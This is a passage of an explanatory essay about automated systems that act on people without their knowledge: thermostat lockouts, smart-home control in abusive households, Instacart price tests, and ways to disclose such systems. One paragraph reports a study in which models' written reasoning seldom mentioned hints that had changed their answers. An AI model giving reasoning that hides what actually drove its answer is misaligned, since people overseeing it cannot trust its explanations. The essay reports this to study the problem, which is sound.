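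Customers in Colorado were less able to refuse. On 30 August 2022, Xcel Energy locked about 22,000 thermostats for several hours after an unexpected outage coincided with hot weather. Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* describes one man who couldn't lower his below 78 or 79 °F (about 26 °C), and some customers reported 88 °F (31 °C) indoors. Customers had joined the programme for a $100 credit and $25 a year. It "typically allows customers to override", according to Colorado Politics' *Xcel Energy remotely adjusts thermostats during power emergency* (2022), and Xcel had never locked them out in the programme's six years. That history probably made the lockout more surprising, since customers had learned from experience that they could always refuse.

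In a follow-up by Denver7, one man said Xcel had locked his thermostat although he had never enrolled. A woman whose house reached 80 °F paid $99 for a repair call, but the technician found nothing wrong. She wasn't in that programme but had joined an older one about a decade earlier. Nobody seems to have checked these accounts independently. An Xcel vice-president agreed that the company should communicate better.

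It is hard to say whether customers get a fair price. Davis-Young (2025) reports in *Arizona utilities offering payments for thermostat control when power grid strained* that Salt River Project, an Arizona utility, pays customers $50 for joining and $25 a year. It can adjust more than 100,000 devices to save up to 125 megawatts, or roughly 1.25 kilowatts each. The Spokesman-Review's *Why more Washington state utilities want to remotely control your thermostat* gives a wholesale price of around $1,000 a megawatt-hour during a severe cold spell in the north-west in 2024. At that price, two hours of savings from one Arizona thermostat would be worth $2.50, and seven such events would be worth $17.50 a summer. By that measure $25 a year doesn't look stingy, but the larger saving comes from power plants the utility never has to build, and an energy researcher Davis-Young interviewed says the incentives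 tend to be small. Only about 10% of the utility's customers had joined in five years.

### When the thermostat's maker signs people up

According to ecobee's *Grid Resiliency*, a page that markets the service to utilities, only about 20% of customers actively join traditional programmes. The manufacturer therefore enrols eligible thermostats itself, announces this by email and in its app, and lets people opt out. In the summer of 2025 it ran 11 events with more than 143,000 devices, and participation averaged 73%. Afterwards it emailed customers to thank them and promote the utilities' own programmes.

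Households bought the ecobee thermostat for their own comfort, but by default the manufacturer now also uses it to help the grid. In a pilot in Kansas and Missouri with 15,000 devices, ecobee counted fewer than ten customer calls and described the result as "customer approved". An outside firm analysed the summer's results for the company, so the participation figures may well be sound. The small number of calls is much weaker evidence of approval, because people who don't notice a change, or who blame the weather for it, don't call.

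Even when people have the right to override an automated system, they may not use it if one company sets the rule and another company's device contradicts it. TMJ4's *Customers weigh comfort against savings in We Energies Smart Thermostat program* reports on a pilot in Wisconsin with more than 8,000 customers. The utility says they can override any event and keep their rewards. When Rosana Hernandez tried, her Google Nest warned that she could lose them, so she reasonably left the setting alone. About 20 minutes later, the thermostat showed 83 °F (28 °C).

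A lock may not be necessary. *Digital Dispatch and Demand Response during Grid Emergencies* (Anderson, Brewer and Ramadhani, 2025) uses data from ecobee thermostats during a ten-day heatwave in California in 2022. Many households in automated programmes overrode the adjustments, and their average response was only 0.4 °F. On the seventh day, the state sent an emergency message to 27 million phones asking people to cut nonessential power "if health allows". Overrides fell sharply and the average response rose to 1.1 °F. People could still refuse, but more of them accepted the change once they knew what it was for.

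The finding comes from one message in one crisis, and the households had volunteered their data. A utility also couldn't rely on such messages every week, since the researchers found that responses to routine appeals were clearly fading by the third day. Still, the finding suggests that a supervisor should explain an unwelcome instruction before anyone considers making it compulsory.

### The right to the last word

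In *Technology paternalism*, Spiekermann and Pallas (2006) worried about machines that restrict people for their own good. An early example is a car that beeps until its driver fastens the seat belt. Such machines act by themselves, following coded rules that the people affected may be unable to overrule. In response, Spiekermann and Pallas suggest a general "right for the last word". Brey (2006), in *Freedom and Privacy in Ambient Intelligence*, similarly warned that technology designed to extend people's freedom could also limit it.

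The Colorado lock only partly fits the definition, because although customers couldn't overrule it, Xcel imposed it to protect the grid and not for the customers' own good. A blackout during a heatwave can kill people, including those who never joined any programme. If every household can overrule such a lock in an emergency, some may do so and put their neighbours at risk.

The right should therefore be strongest when the person using it bears the consequences. A driver without a seat belt mainly endangers himself. Saab's 2005 alcohol lock concept, cited by Spiekermann and Pallas, was meant to discourage drunk driving, and a drunk driver who overruled it would endanger everyone else on the road. A smoke alarm in a block of flats protects the neighbours as well as the cook it annoys. As a compromise, many smoke alarms have a button that silences them for several minutes.

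In the flat, the fall sensor belongs in both categories. If it goes off while one of the adults is in a meeting, that adult shouldn't be able to dismiss the alarm without somebody checking on the grandmother. But she may prefer some risk of lying on the floor after a fall to having a device watch her in her bedroom, and overruling her would be paternalism. A reasonable rule would let her switch the sensor off but not let the adults silence an alarm. That rule is much harder to apply if she has dementia and can't judge the risk.

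Employers complicate this further because they can present a rule as a safety measure when it also helps them supervise workers. *Ubiquitous technologies, cultural logics and paternalism in industrial workplaces* (Kinder, Ball and Busby, 2007) applies the idea to British road maintenance and construction. In the flat, a care agency might say it wants the lock's records to know that its carers are safe, but the same records would also show that the carer arrived eight minutes late.

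The Colorado rule also made no visible distinction between a healthy couple and a frail person living alone. The Daily Dot's *Colorado Woman's Smart Thermostat Warns Her Not to Lower AC* describes a video in which a woman asked for easier opt-outs for households with infants or elderly residents. The outlet couldn't verify her story, but her request is sensible whether or not the story is true. A utility could allow an override on health grounds and accept that a few people will abuse it.

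### The person who set it up

In a household, whoever installed the system usually has the final say over it. In a 2019 study of 18 people who shared smart homes, most of whom had driven the purchases, Christine Geeng and Franziska Roesner, computer scientists at the University of Washington, found that the installer had an outsized role in choosing, controlling and repairing devices. The others voiced few privacy concerns, though the researchers warned that this might be because they had talked mostly to the enthusiasts. The early Nest owners in Yang and Newman's study fit the same pattern.

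A supervisor agent could spread control more evenly or concentrate it. With a language model, the grandmother could say that she is cold instead of learning an app. Alexa+ might recognise her voice, but that wouldn't give her any authority. If the account holder has told the supervisor to keep heating costs down, the supervisor still needs a rule for whose request to follow. A supervisor also puts the lock, camera, heating and shopping under one account, whereas a partner might previously have controlled some of them separately.

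Smart devices that obey the account holder are dangerous in an abusive relationship. In 2018 Nellie Bowles of the New York Times interviewed more than 30 people about smart devices in domestic abuse, including victims, lawyers, shelter workers and emergency responders. One woman's air conditioner switched off without her touching it. Another woman's front door code changed every day. Some abusers had moved out but still controlled the devices from their phones. The interviews can't establish how common such abuse is, but they show that it doesn't require hacking, because the abuser is often the legitimate account holder.

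With a supervisor, an abuser wouldn't have to watch the camera or change the heating himself. He could ask for a message whenever somebody visits, and the supervisor would treat this as an ordinary household instruction. Its log might help the victim prove what happened, but it might also show the abuser that she had booked a taxi to a shelter.

The obvious safeguards can therefore backfire. If every resident can read the whole log, the abuser can read it too. If the system announces each change of permissions, he learns that she has removed his access. Bowles's sources warned that removing devices can also escalate a conflict. Residents need some way to cut off remote access from inside the home, and probably confidential help in deciding when to use it. A 2022 American law offers a partial precedent by requiring phone companies to separate a survivor's line from an abuser's account on request.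 A shared home is harder to separate because everyone in it uses the same front door.

### What the platform's owner could gain

The company behind the supervisor can profit from decisions that look like routine housekeeping. Suppose the household spends 150 euros a week on groceries through the supervisor, or 7,800 euros a year. If a shop pays the company a 3% commission, the company earns 234 euros a year, nearly twice what the household would pay for a subscription at 10 euros a month. The company could also favour its own devices by making a rival's thermostat slower to set up or leaving it out of the best automations.

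There is evidence of steering in older products. In 2017 the consultancy Bain tested shopping through Alexa. In categories where Amazon had its own product, Alexa recommended that product first 17% of the time, although such products made up about 2% of sales. The test is old, and price or availability might explain some of the difference, but a person shopping through a smart speaker hears very few alternatives. Also in 2017, the European Commission fined Google 2.42 billion euros for favouring its own shopping service in search results, and the EU's highest court upheld the fine in 2024.

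Some companies have also brought advertising into the home openly. Samsung began testing advertisements on some of its refrigerator screens in the United States in 2025. That July, Amazon's chief executive told investors that advertising could eventually play a role in conversations with Alexa+. Visible advertisements are annoying, but people know that somebody paid for them. A supervisor that fills a shopping basket could promote a product without displaying anything, and the disguised advertisement in Garmin's fitness app shows that a company can present a promotion as help.

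There seems to be no public evidence that any home supervisor sold in 2026 secretly steers purchases or sabotages rival devices. Few households let an agent buy things unasked, so there has been little to measure. Steering would also be hard to recognise. A supervisor may keep choosing the platform's own shop because of a commission, or because that shop has the best connection to the software and delivers on time.

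### Who would a loyal supervisor be loyal to?

One remedy is a legal duty of loyalty. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has argued that companies holding intimate data should owe their users duties like those of a doctor or lawyer, and Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have developed a version for privacy law. Such a duty could forbid a supervisor to choose a shop because it pays a commission. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a company which earns its money from advertising has shareholders whose interests conflict with those of its users, so a broad promise of loyalty may change little. A specific ban on undisclosed commissions seems easier to enforce.

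Lawmakers also have to decide to whom the supervisor owes its duty of loyalty. A lawyer won't normally represent both sides in a divorce, but a supervisor may have to keep working for both spouses while they separate. If the law makes it loyal to the account holder, and that is the husband, it will protect him from the grocer but won't protect his wife.

Running the supervisor at home removes more of the company's influence. The New Atlas writer runs a language model on his own computer, so his data stays in the house and the model works without the internet. He admits that local models lag behind commercial ones, and he avoids comparing the price of the hardware with that of a subscription. For people with the skill, this is probably the best protection against commercial steering. It doesn't reduce inequality within the household and may increase it, because only the person who built the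 system understands it.

Each resident could have a separate supervisor to negotiate for them. The night-shift adult's agent might offer to pay the 4.20 euros for the extra hour of charging, while the grandmother's agent argued for a warm bedroom. This would at least bring the conflict into the open. But bargaining favours whoever has more to offer or a better negotiator. When Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues had language-model agents haggle over consumer goods in 2025, different models got significantly different results for the people they represented. A utility could afford a very good agent, while the grandmother might be using whichever one came free with her phone, and whether her bedroom is warm shouldn't depend on how well that agent bargains.

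A right to switch provider puts pressure on the company without anyone having to prove disloyalty. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has let users of connected products obtain the data those products generate and pass it to another company. The right doesn't cover conclusions the first company has drawn from the data. A family that switched could take years of temperature readings with it, but the new supervisor might have to learn again that one resident gets cold easily. The Act defines a user as someone who owns the product or has a contractual right to use it, such as by renting it, so the carer doesn't qualify and the grandmother may not either.

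Easy switching and a ban on hidden commissions, with local systems for those who want them, would be a practical way to address the company's conflicts of interest. These measures would not settle the conflicts among the people in the flat. The grandmother would benefit more from a dial on her own wall that overrides every app, the supervisor and the utility, within limits that are safe for her. It would cost very little, and she could use it without going through the account holder.

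## Do people know which systems are acting on them?

A dial on the bedroom wall helps the grandmother only if she knows that something has been turning her heating down. If she thinks the weather is making her cold, she will put on a cardigan instead of adjusting the dial. Many people are probably in her position, but the most quoted surveys don't show how many because they measure something slightly different.

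### What the surveys asked

In January 2025 the polling company Gallup (2025) announced that almost two-thirds of Americans use AI without being aware of it. Maese, in *Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing It*, reports that the figure came from a web survey of nearly 4,000 US adults between 26 November and 4 December 2024. Gallup asked whether they had used an AI-enabled product in the past seven days, and 36% said yes, 50% said no and 14% weren't sure. The headline figure of 64% combines the last two groups. Gallup then asked the same people about six kinds of product (voice assistants, navigation, weather forecasts, social media, streaming and online shopping), and found that 99% had used at least one of them that week.

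Much of this gap depends on whether a weather forecast counts as AI. Someone who checked the forecast and answered "no" has a reasonable case. Voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri are a fairer test, because they plainly fit Gallup's definition of AI as computer systems that do tasks normally requiring human intelligence. Half of all adults had used one that week, as had 35% of those who said they had used no AI and 47% of those who weren't sure. The assistant users in these two groups make up about 24% of all adults, or nearly half of everyone who had used an assistant. That is far below 64% and is probably the better number.

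*Artificial intelligence in daily life* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compared the public with AI experts. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024, and only 27% said they interacted with AI several times a day or more. Among the experts, 79% thought that people in the United States did so. The experts probably had in mind systems that most people don't think of. But neither group counted actual interactions, and the experts were guessing about other people's.

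Pew repeated the question in February 2026, asking 5,119 adults, "Just your impression, how often do you interact with artificial intelligence (AI)?" (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). This time 36% said several times a day or more. The share had fallen from 28% in December 2022 to 22% in February 2024 and then begun to rise. Spam filters and recommendation systems surely didn't become rarer in those 14 months. More likely, the word "AI" changed its meaning for many people after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. When Gottfried and colleagues asked for the first kind of AI that came to mind, 29% named chatbots, 2% named virtual assistants, and fewer than one in 200 named AI agents. If people increasingly take "AI" to mean ChatGPT, a rise in these answers may show little except that they use chatbots more.

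People also seemed surprisingly sure about their own equipment. Among those with a thermostat, 13% said it used AI, 83% said it didn't, and only 4% were unsure. Nobody checked whether these answers were correct. The question also covered only devices in people's own homes, so the carer could truthfully answer "no" to every item even though she works evenings in view of a camera.

Surveys like these are good evidence of what people believe and want. McClain and colleagues found that 59% of the public felt they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives, and that 55% wanted more control. But these surveys can't count the systems that people have never noticed. A shopper can't report that a shop is testing prices on her if she doesn't know about it.

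A knowledge test avoids part of the problem. Pew Research Center's *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* describes one from December 2022, in which people had to identify six common uses of AI. About three in ten got all six right, and only about half recognised the spam filter. But people who recognise a spam filter as AI in a questionnaire may not know what their own filter has done.

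### What the news feed left out

Researchers learn more when they show people what one particular system has done to them. Motahhare Eslami and her colleagues did this in 2015 with 40 Facebook users, 25 of whom didn't know that an algorithm chose which posts appeared in their news feed. The researchers built a tool that displayed each person's feed beside everything their friends had posted. People who hadn't known about the filter were surprised and often angry, and they minded most when posts from close friends or family were missing. Many had noticed missing posts before and had assumed that their friends were choosing not to share things with them.

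The study was small and is now old, and few people today would be astonished to learn that an app ranks what they see. Knowledge of the details has lagged. In 2018 Pew directed 963 American Facebook users to a page listing the interests and traits Facebook had assigned to them for advertising. Of these, 74% hadn't known that the list existed, and 27% said it described them badly. In a Norwegian survey that Anne-Britt Gran, Peter Booth and Taina Bucher published in 2020, 61% reported little or no awareness of algorithms. People seem able to learn fairly quickly that a type of system exists without learning what it has recorded about them.

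Facebook's users at least had accounts, and with them a page of settings to look at. Bystanders usually have neither.

### Guests, nannies and tenants

Karola Marky and her colleagues interviewed 21 young adults in 2020 about visiting other people's smart homes. The visitors wanted much the same privacy as the owners of such devices, but they had no way to judge what the devices might do with their data or to give the devices their preferences. For another 2020 paper, Shrirang Mare, Franziska Roesner and Tadayoshi Kohno surveyed 554 Airbnb guests and 82 hosts. Guests tended to like smart devices and even saw them as a luxury, but 90% didn't want their host to see their internet history, and one host in five wanted to see it.

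The closest research to the carer's situation is probably a set of interviews with 25 nannies and other childcare workers in American homes, which Julia Bernd and her colleagues published in 2022. The workers' feelings about an employer's cameras often depended on what the employer did with the recordings and whether the cameras seemed likely to make a difficult relationship worse. Their employers' power over them limited what they could ask for, so a nanny who knows about a camera may still not feel able to object to it.

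The same would be true of the carer. If the adults tell her about the hall camera, she may decide that she could lose her job by complaining. Knowing about it would still help her, because she could make a private phone call on the stairs instead of in the hall.

There is less research on tenants. In 2019, tenants of a Manhattan building won physical keys in a legal settlement after their landlord fitted an entrance lock that worked through a phone app. They knew about the lock because they had to get past it every day. Tenants have no such occasion to notice a sensor that sends their landlord readings of how damp a flat is, or how many people seem to be sleeping there.

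None of this shows how many guests or carers are unaware of the devices around them. Interviews are badly suited to that question, because a nanny who has never discovered the camera can't describe working in front of it.

### Recordings in the consulting room

Patients can be in a similar position when a doctor uses an ambient scribe, an AI tool that records appointments and drafts medical notes. In November 2025 a patient called Jose Saucedo sued Sharp HealthCare, a hospital group in San Diego. He alleged that a doctor had used Abridge's scribe to record his appointment that July without telling him. He says he found out from his medical notes, which stated that he had been told about the recording and had agreed to it. He estimates in his complaint that the same thing may have happened to more than 100,000 patients.

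These are one side's allegations, and filing a complaint doesn't prove them. If the notes did falsely record consent, that is more troubling than a doctor forgetting to ask, because the false record would remove the patient's best evidence that nobody had asked him.

In June 2025 NHS England's national chief clinical information officer warned that clinicians were widely using ambient tools that did not meet the health service's standards. This is good evidence that clinicians used some tools in consultations before anyone had checked them properly, but it doesn't show that doctors hid them from patients.

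Patients who agree to an ambient scribe may not know what it does. Researchers at NYU Langone Health asked 103 patients whether they would consent to one. About 82% said they would when given basic information, but only 55% did when also told about the AI features, where the data would be stored and which companies were involved. Roughly a quarter would therefore have agreed to something they would have refused with more information. A patient who says yes to "Do you mind if I use something to help with my notes?" may not have agreed to what the tool actually does.

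### The price of eggs

The hidden grocery price in the invented flat has a close real counterpart. Instacart, an American company, runs an app for ordering groceries from many supermarket chains. In September 2025 three organisations, Groundwork Collaborative, Consumer Reports and More Perfect Union, arranged for volunteers to fill identical baskets on the app at the same moment. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes five such tests in four cities. Four took place by video call and one in a conference room. The volunteers sent in screenshots of the prices, and they chose to collect their groceries from the same store so that delivery costs couldn't explain any differences. There were 437 volunteers, but the researchers discarded many incomplete or mistaken submissions, which left 193.

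About three-quarters of the items had more than one price. At one Safeway in Washington, a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. Where prices differed, the gap between the lowest and highest averaged 13%. Whole baskets varied less, since a shopper shown a high price for eggs might see a low one for peanut butter. At a Safeway in Seattle, the same basket came to $114.34 for some people and $123.93 for others, and only 8% saw the lowest total.

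Groundwork Collaborative calculates that differences of this size could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year. That is probably too high for most families, because it seems to compare always getting the highest total with always getting the lowest. At the Target store in Ohio, nearly 63% of shoppers saw one of the two lowest totals. A household assigned to a random group for each order there would have paid an average of about 2% above the minimum, or about $350 a year on the same annual grocery bill.

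The tests also don't seem to have tailored prices to individual shoppers. The researchers looked for links between prices and shoppers' age, race, gender, income and use of Instacart, and found nothing meaningful, although 193 people is a small sample. Instacart said that it assigned shoppers at random and used no personal data, according to Reuters' *N.Y. AG Demands Instacart Hand Over Price Test Info* (2026). It also complained that the report had confused price tests with "surveillance pricing", according to Insurance Journal's *Instacart to Pay $60 Million in FTC Consumer Protection Case* (2025). The evidence suggests that Instacart was right about this, and that it was experimenting on its customers rather than working out what each of them would pay.

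Instacart told retailers on its website that "End shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment", and described the price changes for any one shopper as negligible.

### What the shoppers could not do

Most obviously, shoppers lost the chance to argue. In a shop, a customer who hears the person in front pay $3.99 for eggs can ask the cashier for the same price, but someone ordering on an app can't overhear what other customers pay.

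Choosing another shop also became harder. Suppose someone sees eggs for $4.79 on Instacart and switches to a shop that sells them for $4.50. She thinks she has compared the two shops' prices, but other people were getting the first shop's eggs for $3.99. Switching might not have helped anyway, because the researchers ran a smaller check with 88 volunteers in November and found signs of similar tests at Albertsons, Costco, Kroger and Sprouts.

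A shopper who knew about the tests could, for instance, have checked the same item on her husband's phone. Otherwise she was likely to take even the discounts at face value. Every volunteer at one Washington store saw ketchup at $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price beside it ranged from $5.29 to $5.59, which gave those who saw a higher figure more reason to think they had found a bargain.

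The one harm that the price tests don't illustrate is wrong data going uncorrected, since nobody has shown that the tests used personal data. But Instacart told the researchers that food brands advertising on its platform may use data on shoppers' behaviour to decide who gets a discount. If the family in the flat buys nappies for a visiting niece, such a system could classify them as new parents and offer them the wrong discounts for months. They would have no reason to correct the error, just as most of the Facebook users in Pew's 2018 study had no reason to correct a list they had never heard of.

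No one could report a fault, because each price looked ordinary on its own. It took hundreds of people shopping at the same time to reveal the pattern. The findings came out on 9 December 2025, and Instacart ended the price tests on 22 December, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. The company had faced pressure from angry customers and from at least 12 members of Congress, who had written to it or its regulator. It still lets shops and brands test different promotions. Associated Press' *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025) notes that the tests were meant to teach retailers what customers would pay, much as chains charge different prices in different branches. The comparison is fair up to a point, but a customer can check the price in another branch.

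Finally, people who don't know about a system blame the wrong cause for its effects. Somebody who paid too much for pasta from Target through Instacart would naturally blame Target. But Target told the researchers that it had no business relationship with Instacart and didn't set the prices there. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices, added its own charge, and had been testing how large that charge should be. Other shoppers presumably blamed inflation. Eslami's participants had made the same kind of mistake about their friends, with more serious personal consequences. The woman in Colorado who called a technician for a working air conditioner may have made it too.

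It is still unclear how often companies set prices person by person. In October 2026 the FTC (2026), the American consumer-protection regulator, ordered nine companies to hand over information about the practice. Smalley (2026), in *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay*, lists Instacart, Target, Walmart and Uber among them. The orders also cover pay for gig workers, who could likewise be unable to tell how their pay is set. A shopper has little hope of working out from her phone how a company sets a price when a regulator has to use its legal powers to find out.

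### Spam filters and antilock brakes

People don't necessarily need to know about every system that affects them. An antilock system releases and reapplies a car's brakes many times a second to keep the wheels from locking, and it works just as well for a driver who has never heard of it. Hardly anyone wants a message about each email that a spam filter blocks.

Eslami's study gives this view some support. When the researchers contacted their participants again two to six months later, most were about as satisfied with Facebook as they had been before they knew about the algorithm, but they felt more in control and used the site more actively.

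The familiar examples meet four conditions. The system's purpose doesn't conflict with what the person wants, a single mistake usually does little harm, the person can notice the effect, and someone is responsible when it goes wrong. Other systems meet these conditions much less well.

| System and person affected | Shared goal | Small stakes | Noticeable effect | Someone accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
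| Antilock brakes, driver | Yes | No | Yes, the pedal shudders | The carmaker |
| Spam filter, recipient | Yes | Usually | Yes, in the spam folder | The email provider |
| Spam filter, sender | Partly | Not always | No | Hard to tell |
| Instacart's price tests, shopper | No | For one order | No | Shop, brand or Instacart |
| Hall camera, carer | Partly | No | No | The adults, if she knows to ask |

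Car brakes fall far short of one of the conditions, since a driver's life may depend on them. People accept this because carmakers test brakes, a warning light comes on when the system fails, and a court can hold the maker responsible. Strong accountability can evidently make up for high stakes. It helps much less when a company's goals conflict with those of the people its system acts on, because the company may then be doing exactly what it intended.

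Whether the stakes are small also depends on whether they are measured per order or across all orders. Instacart called its price changes negligible, and for a single order they nearly were. But the company handled almost 300 million orders in 2024, so an extra dollar on each would have come to nearly $300 million, even though no single customer would have lost enough to make a complaint worthwhile.

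The spam filter appears twice in the table because the answer can change with the person. For the recipient, it is among the most harmless background systems. A job applicant whose email it misfiles may conclude that the employer wasn't interested, and never write again. Smit (2026), in *Ambient presence in AI cities. For whom?*, makes a similar point about the Marineterrein, a former naval site in Amsterdam where people swim in summer and some sleep at night because they have nowhere else to go. A place that senses people's presence might feel welcoming to a swimmer but threatening to someone asleep on a bench. Smit, a designer, suggests that such systems may need a little friction, so that people know the systems are there and can question them.

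The grandmother is a harder case than any in the table. She can feel the effect, because her room is cold. The accountable adults live in the same flat and would turn the heating up at once if she complained. But rooms get cold for many reasons, and nothing in hers shows that the cold came from a decision about the price of electricity.

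## What could tell people that a system is acting on them, and what does the law require?

Designers have proposed many ways to tell people that a background system is acting on them, from a light on a camera to a public register of a city's algorithms. Most of these help people who already suspect something and go looking, but do much less for people like the grandmother in the flat, who have no reason to. The law doesn't help her much either, because the European Union's strictest duties on AI start in December 2027 at the earliest, and private households are exempt from most of them.

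### Asking a system why

Victoria Bellotti and Keith Edwards argued for intelligibility in 2001. They said that systems which act on guesses about people's circumstances will often guess wrong, because sensors miss much of what matters to the people in a room. Such a system should therefore show people what it can sense, what it has inferred, what it has done and who else receives information about them. How much control it gives people should depend on how much doubt there is about what they want. If the doubt is slight, the system can act and let them correct it. If there is more doubt, it should ask for confirmation first, and if it has no basis for a guess, it should offer a choice. By this standard, the supervisor in the flat could dim the hall light without asking but would have to ask before it cooled an old woman's bedroom.

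Brian Lim, Anind Dey and Daniel Avrahami tested automatically generated explanations of a system's decisions with more than 200 people in 2009. Participants saw examples of the system's inputs and decisions with different kinds of explanations, then answered questions about how it worked. Explanations of why the system had done something gave people a better understanding of it and more trust in it than explanations of why it had not done something else. Lim and Dey later found that explanations could lower people's opinion of a system that behaved correctly if they showed that its confidence was low. A company that sells a supervisor therefore has a reason to hide low confidence, even though showing it would help the household decide when to check the supervisor's work.

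The people in the 2009 experiment received explanations without asking, but the grandmother would have to ask for hers. Language models help here because she could ask a voice assistant "Why is my room cold?" without ever having heard of the supervisor.

But the answer might be wrong. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models hints that changed their answers to test questions, then checked whether the models' written reasoning mentioned the hints. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them only 25% of the time on average. Newer models may do better, but the result is another reason to build explanations from the log of prices and commands.

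### Seams that people can see

In 2003, Matthew Chalmers and Ian MacColl took up a remark of Weiser's about "beautiful seams" and argued that designers shouldn't always hide the joins between systems. *Seamful design* shows people where one system ends and another begins, or where a system's knowledge runs out, so that they can work around these limits or even use them.

Chalmers's group in Glasgow tried the idea in an outdoor game called Treasure. Players with handheld computers collected virtual coins, many of them outside Wi-Fi range, and had to return to coverage to bank them. Rivals within coverage could steal the coins first. Players learned where coverage ended and built tactics around it. But they had a good reason to care about coverage, and a tired person at home may not.

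In the flat, a seam could be a thermostat dial that a small motor turned to 19 when the supervisor changed the setting. The grandmother could see the dial from her chair and turn it back. A light beside it could show that a program, rather than one of the adults, had moved it.

But small lights are easy to miss. Rebecca Portnoff and colleagues found in 2015 that 45% of people noticed a laptop's webcam light come on while they were working at the computer, but only 5% noticed it while working on paper in front of the computer. A warning on the screen raised these figures to 93% and 59%. The carer taking off her coat in the hall is more like the people working on paper, so she would probably miss a red dot on the camera.

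### Signs and registers in public places

Digital Trust for Places and Routines is an open standard for signs about sensors and AI in public places. Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, began it in 2019 while its plan for a sensor-filled district in Toronto drew strong criticism over privacy. The organisation Helpful Places now maintains it, and cities such as Boston and Long Beach have tried it. Each sign uses icons to show what a system is for, who is responsible for it and whether it can identify people. A code on the sign links to more detail.

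The signs reach people who don't own the system and haven't signed any agreement, which few other kinds of disclosure do. Like the webcam light, they work only if a passer-by looks, and someone in a hurry probably won't scan a code. There seems to be little published evidence on how many people scan the codes. A sign can also show only that a system is present, so people whom a camera has counted or misclassified wouldn't learn that from it.

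Amsterdam and Helsinki launched public algorithm registers in September 2020. Entries in Amsterdam's register describe what a system does, what data it uses, how people oversee it and whom to contact. The first entries covered software that helped detect illegal holiday lets and software that sorted residents' complaints about the streets. Since December 2021, Amsterdam has also required organisations to report the sensors they place in public space, and the city shows these sensors on a map.

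Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen criticised the registers in 2021 because cities chose what to list and could leave out the most contentious uses of algorithms, such as those in policing. This is a serious objection to a voluntary register, but a register can be useful even if few residents read it, because a journalist or councillor can read it and ask about what is missing.

A law that requires disclosure may produce little of it. Since 2023, New York City has enforced a law that requires employers who use certain automated hiring tools to post a bias audit and notify candidates. Student investigators working with Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices. The law leaves employers a lot of room to decide that it doesn't cover their software, so neither the researchers nor job applicants could tell how many of the others were breaking it.

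### Phones that list the devices in a room

Visitors could instead use their phones to find out about the systems around them. In 2020, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University released the IoT Assistant, an app that shows people which sensors are nearby, what they collect and whether there is any way to opt out. The information comes from registries that the owners of buildings and devices fill in. When Jessica Colnago and colleagues interviewed 17 people about such assistants, some wanted only notices and others wanted recommendations or automatic decisions. Several worried about getting too many notices.

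The carer could open such an app in the hall and see the camera listed. But the camera appears only if the adults have registered it, and people who want to film a carer secretly won't do that. Apple and Google solved part of this problem for Bluetooth trackers, the small tags people attach to keys. Since May 2024, iPhones and Android phones have been able to warn their owners that an unknown tracker is moving with them. The phone detects the tracker's signal, so the warning doesn't depend on the honesty of whoever planted it, but the tracker's manufacturer must follow the shared standard. A similar standard for home cameras would help the carer more than a registry would.

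Smit raises a different objection to putting this information on personal devices. He contrasts an ambience that people wear, through glasses or earbuds that interpret a place for their owner using one company's platform, with one that belongs to the place and is available to anyone who enters. If people learn about their surroundings only from personal devices, everyone will have a separate version of the street. In the flat, the grandmother would miss the information because she doesn't carry a phone from room to room. A printed list by the front door would serve both women.

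### Identifiers and logs for agents

In 2024, Alan Chan and colleagues proposed three ways to make AI agents more visible. An *agent identifier* attached to an agent's messages would show that they came from an AI system, and would specify which system and perhaps who was answerable for it. Real-time monitoring would flag troublesome actions as they happened, and activity logs would record what the agent had received and done. In a 2025 paper, Chan and colleagues compared such tools with HTTPS, the protocol that lets a browser check which website it has reached. They wanted shared infrastructure that could tie an agent's actions to a person or company and help people report and undo harm.

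There is very little evidence yet about how these proposals work at scale. They would be most useful where agents deal with strangers. If the carer received a request from the flat's supervisor agent to come at seven instead of half past six, an identifier would let her check that it came from this household.

A log of every heating decision would help the grandmother only if it were complete and she, or someone acting for her, could read it. Ding and colleagues propose six questions to ask of anything an agent stores, and four of them would suit such a log well:

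- what permits this record to influence an action;
- which people, tasks and tools may use it;
- where it came from, and when;
- whether anyone can reverse the decisions that depended on it.

An entry with those details could show that the bedroom cooled at ten past five because of a price alert and a savings rule that one of the adults had set in March. The log would also be a minute-by-minute record of the grandmother's evenings. Ding and colleagues warn that even after a record is deleted, its contents can remain in summaries the agent has made from it. Chan and colleagues also recognise the loss of privacy. A household could reduce that loss by keeping the log at home and deleting routine entries after a few weeks.

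### Notice fatigue

The strongest objection to most of these methods is that people stop reading notices. When Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 students to join a fictitious social network, 74% skipped its privacy policy and 98% missed clauses in the terms of service, including one that required them to hand over a first-born child as payment.

Suppose the carer visits six homes a day, each with nine programs like the flat's. If her phone announced every program at every visit, she would get 54 notices a day and soon switch them off. If it announced only what had changed since her last visit, and each home changed one system a month, she would get about six notices a month. People can cope with rare, meaningful notices. In 2013 Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt analysed more than 25 million security warnings in the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Users clicked past fewer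 than a quarter of the malware and phishing warnings, but 70% of Chrome's warnings about websites' security certificates. The certificate warnings often appeared on harmless sites, which probably taught people to ignore them.

Some methods avoid fatigue because they don't interrupt anyone. An explanation on request, a log and a register need no attention until somebody wants them. Software can check an agent's identifier without involving a person. The motorised dial sits in the room like any other dial. Signs, lights and phone alerts can all cause fatigue, signs probably most of all, since they look the same every day.

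But explanations, logs and registers avoid fatigue because people see them only when they ask, so they may not reach the people who know least. They work best when someone with time and authority asks on others' behalf, as a regulator, a union or a tenants' association could. In a private home, nobody would ask for the grandmother, so the dial on her wall would help her more than a perfect register.

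### Four articles of the EU AI Act

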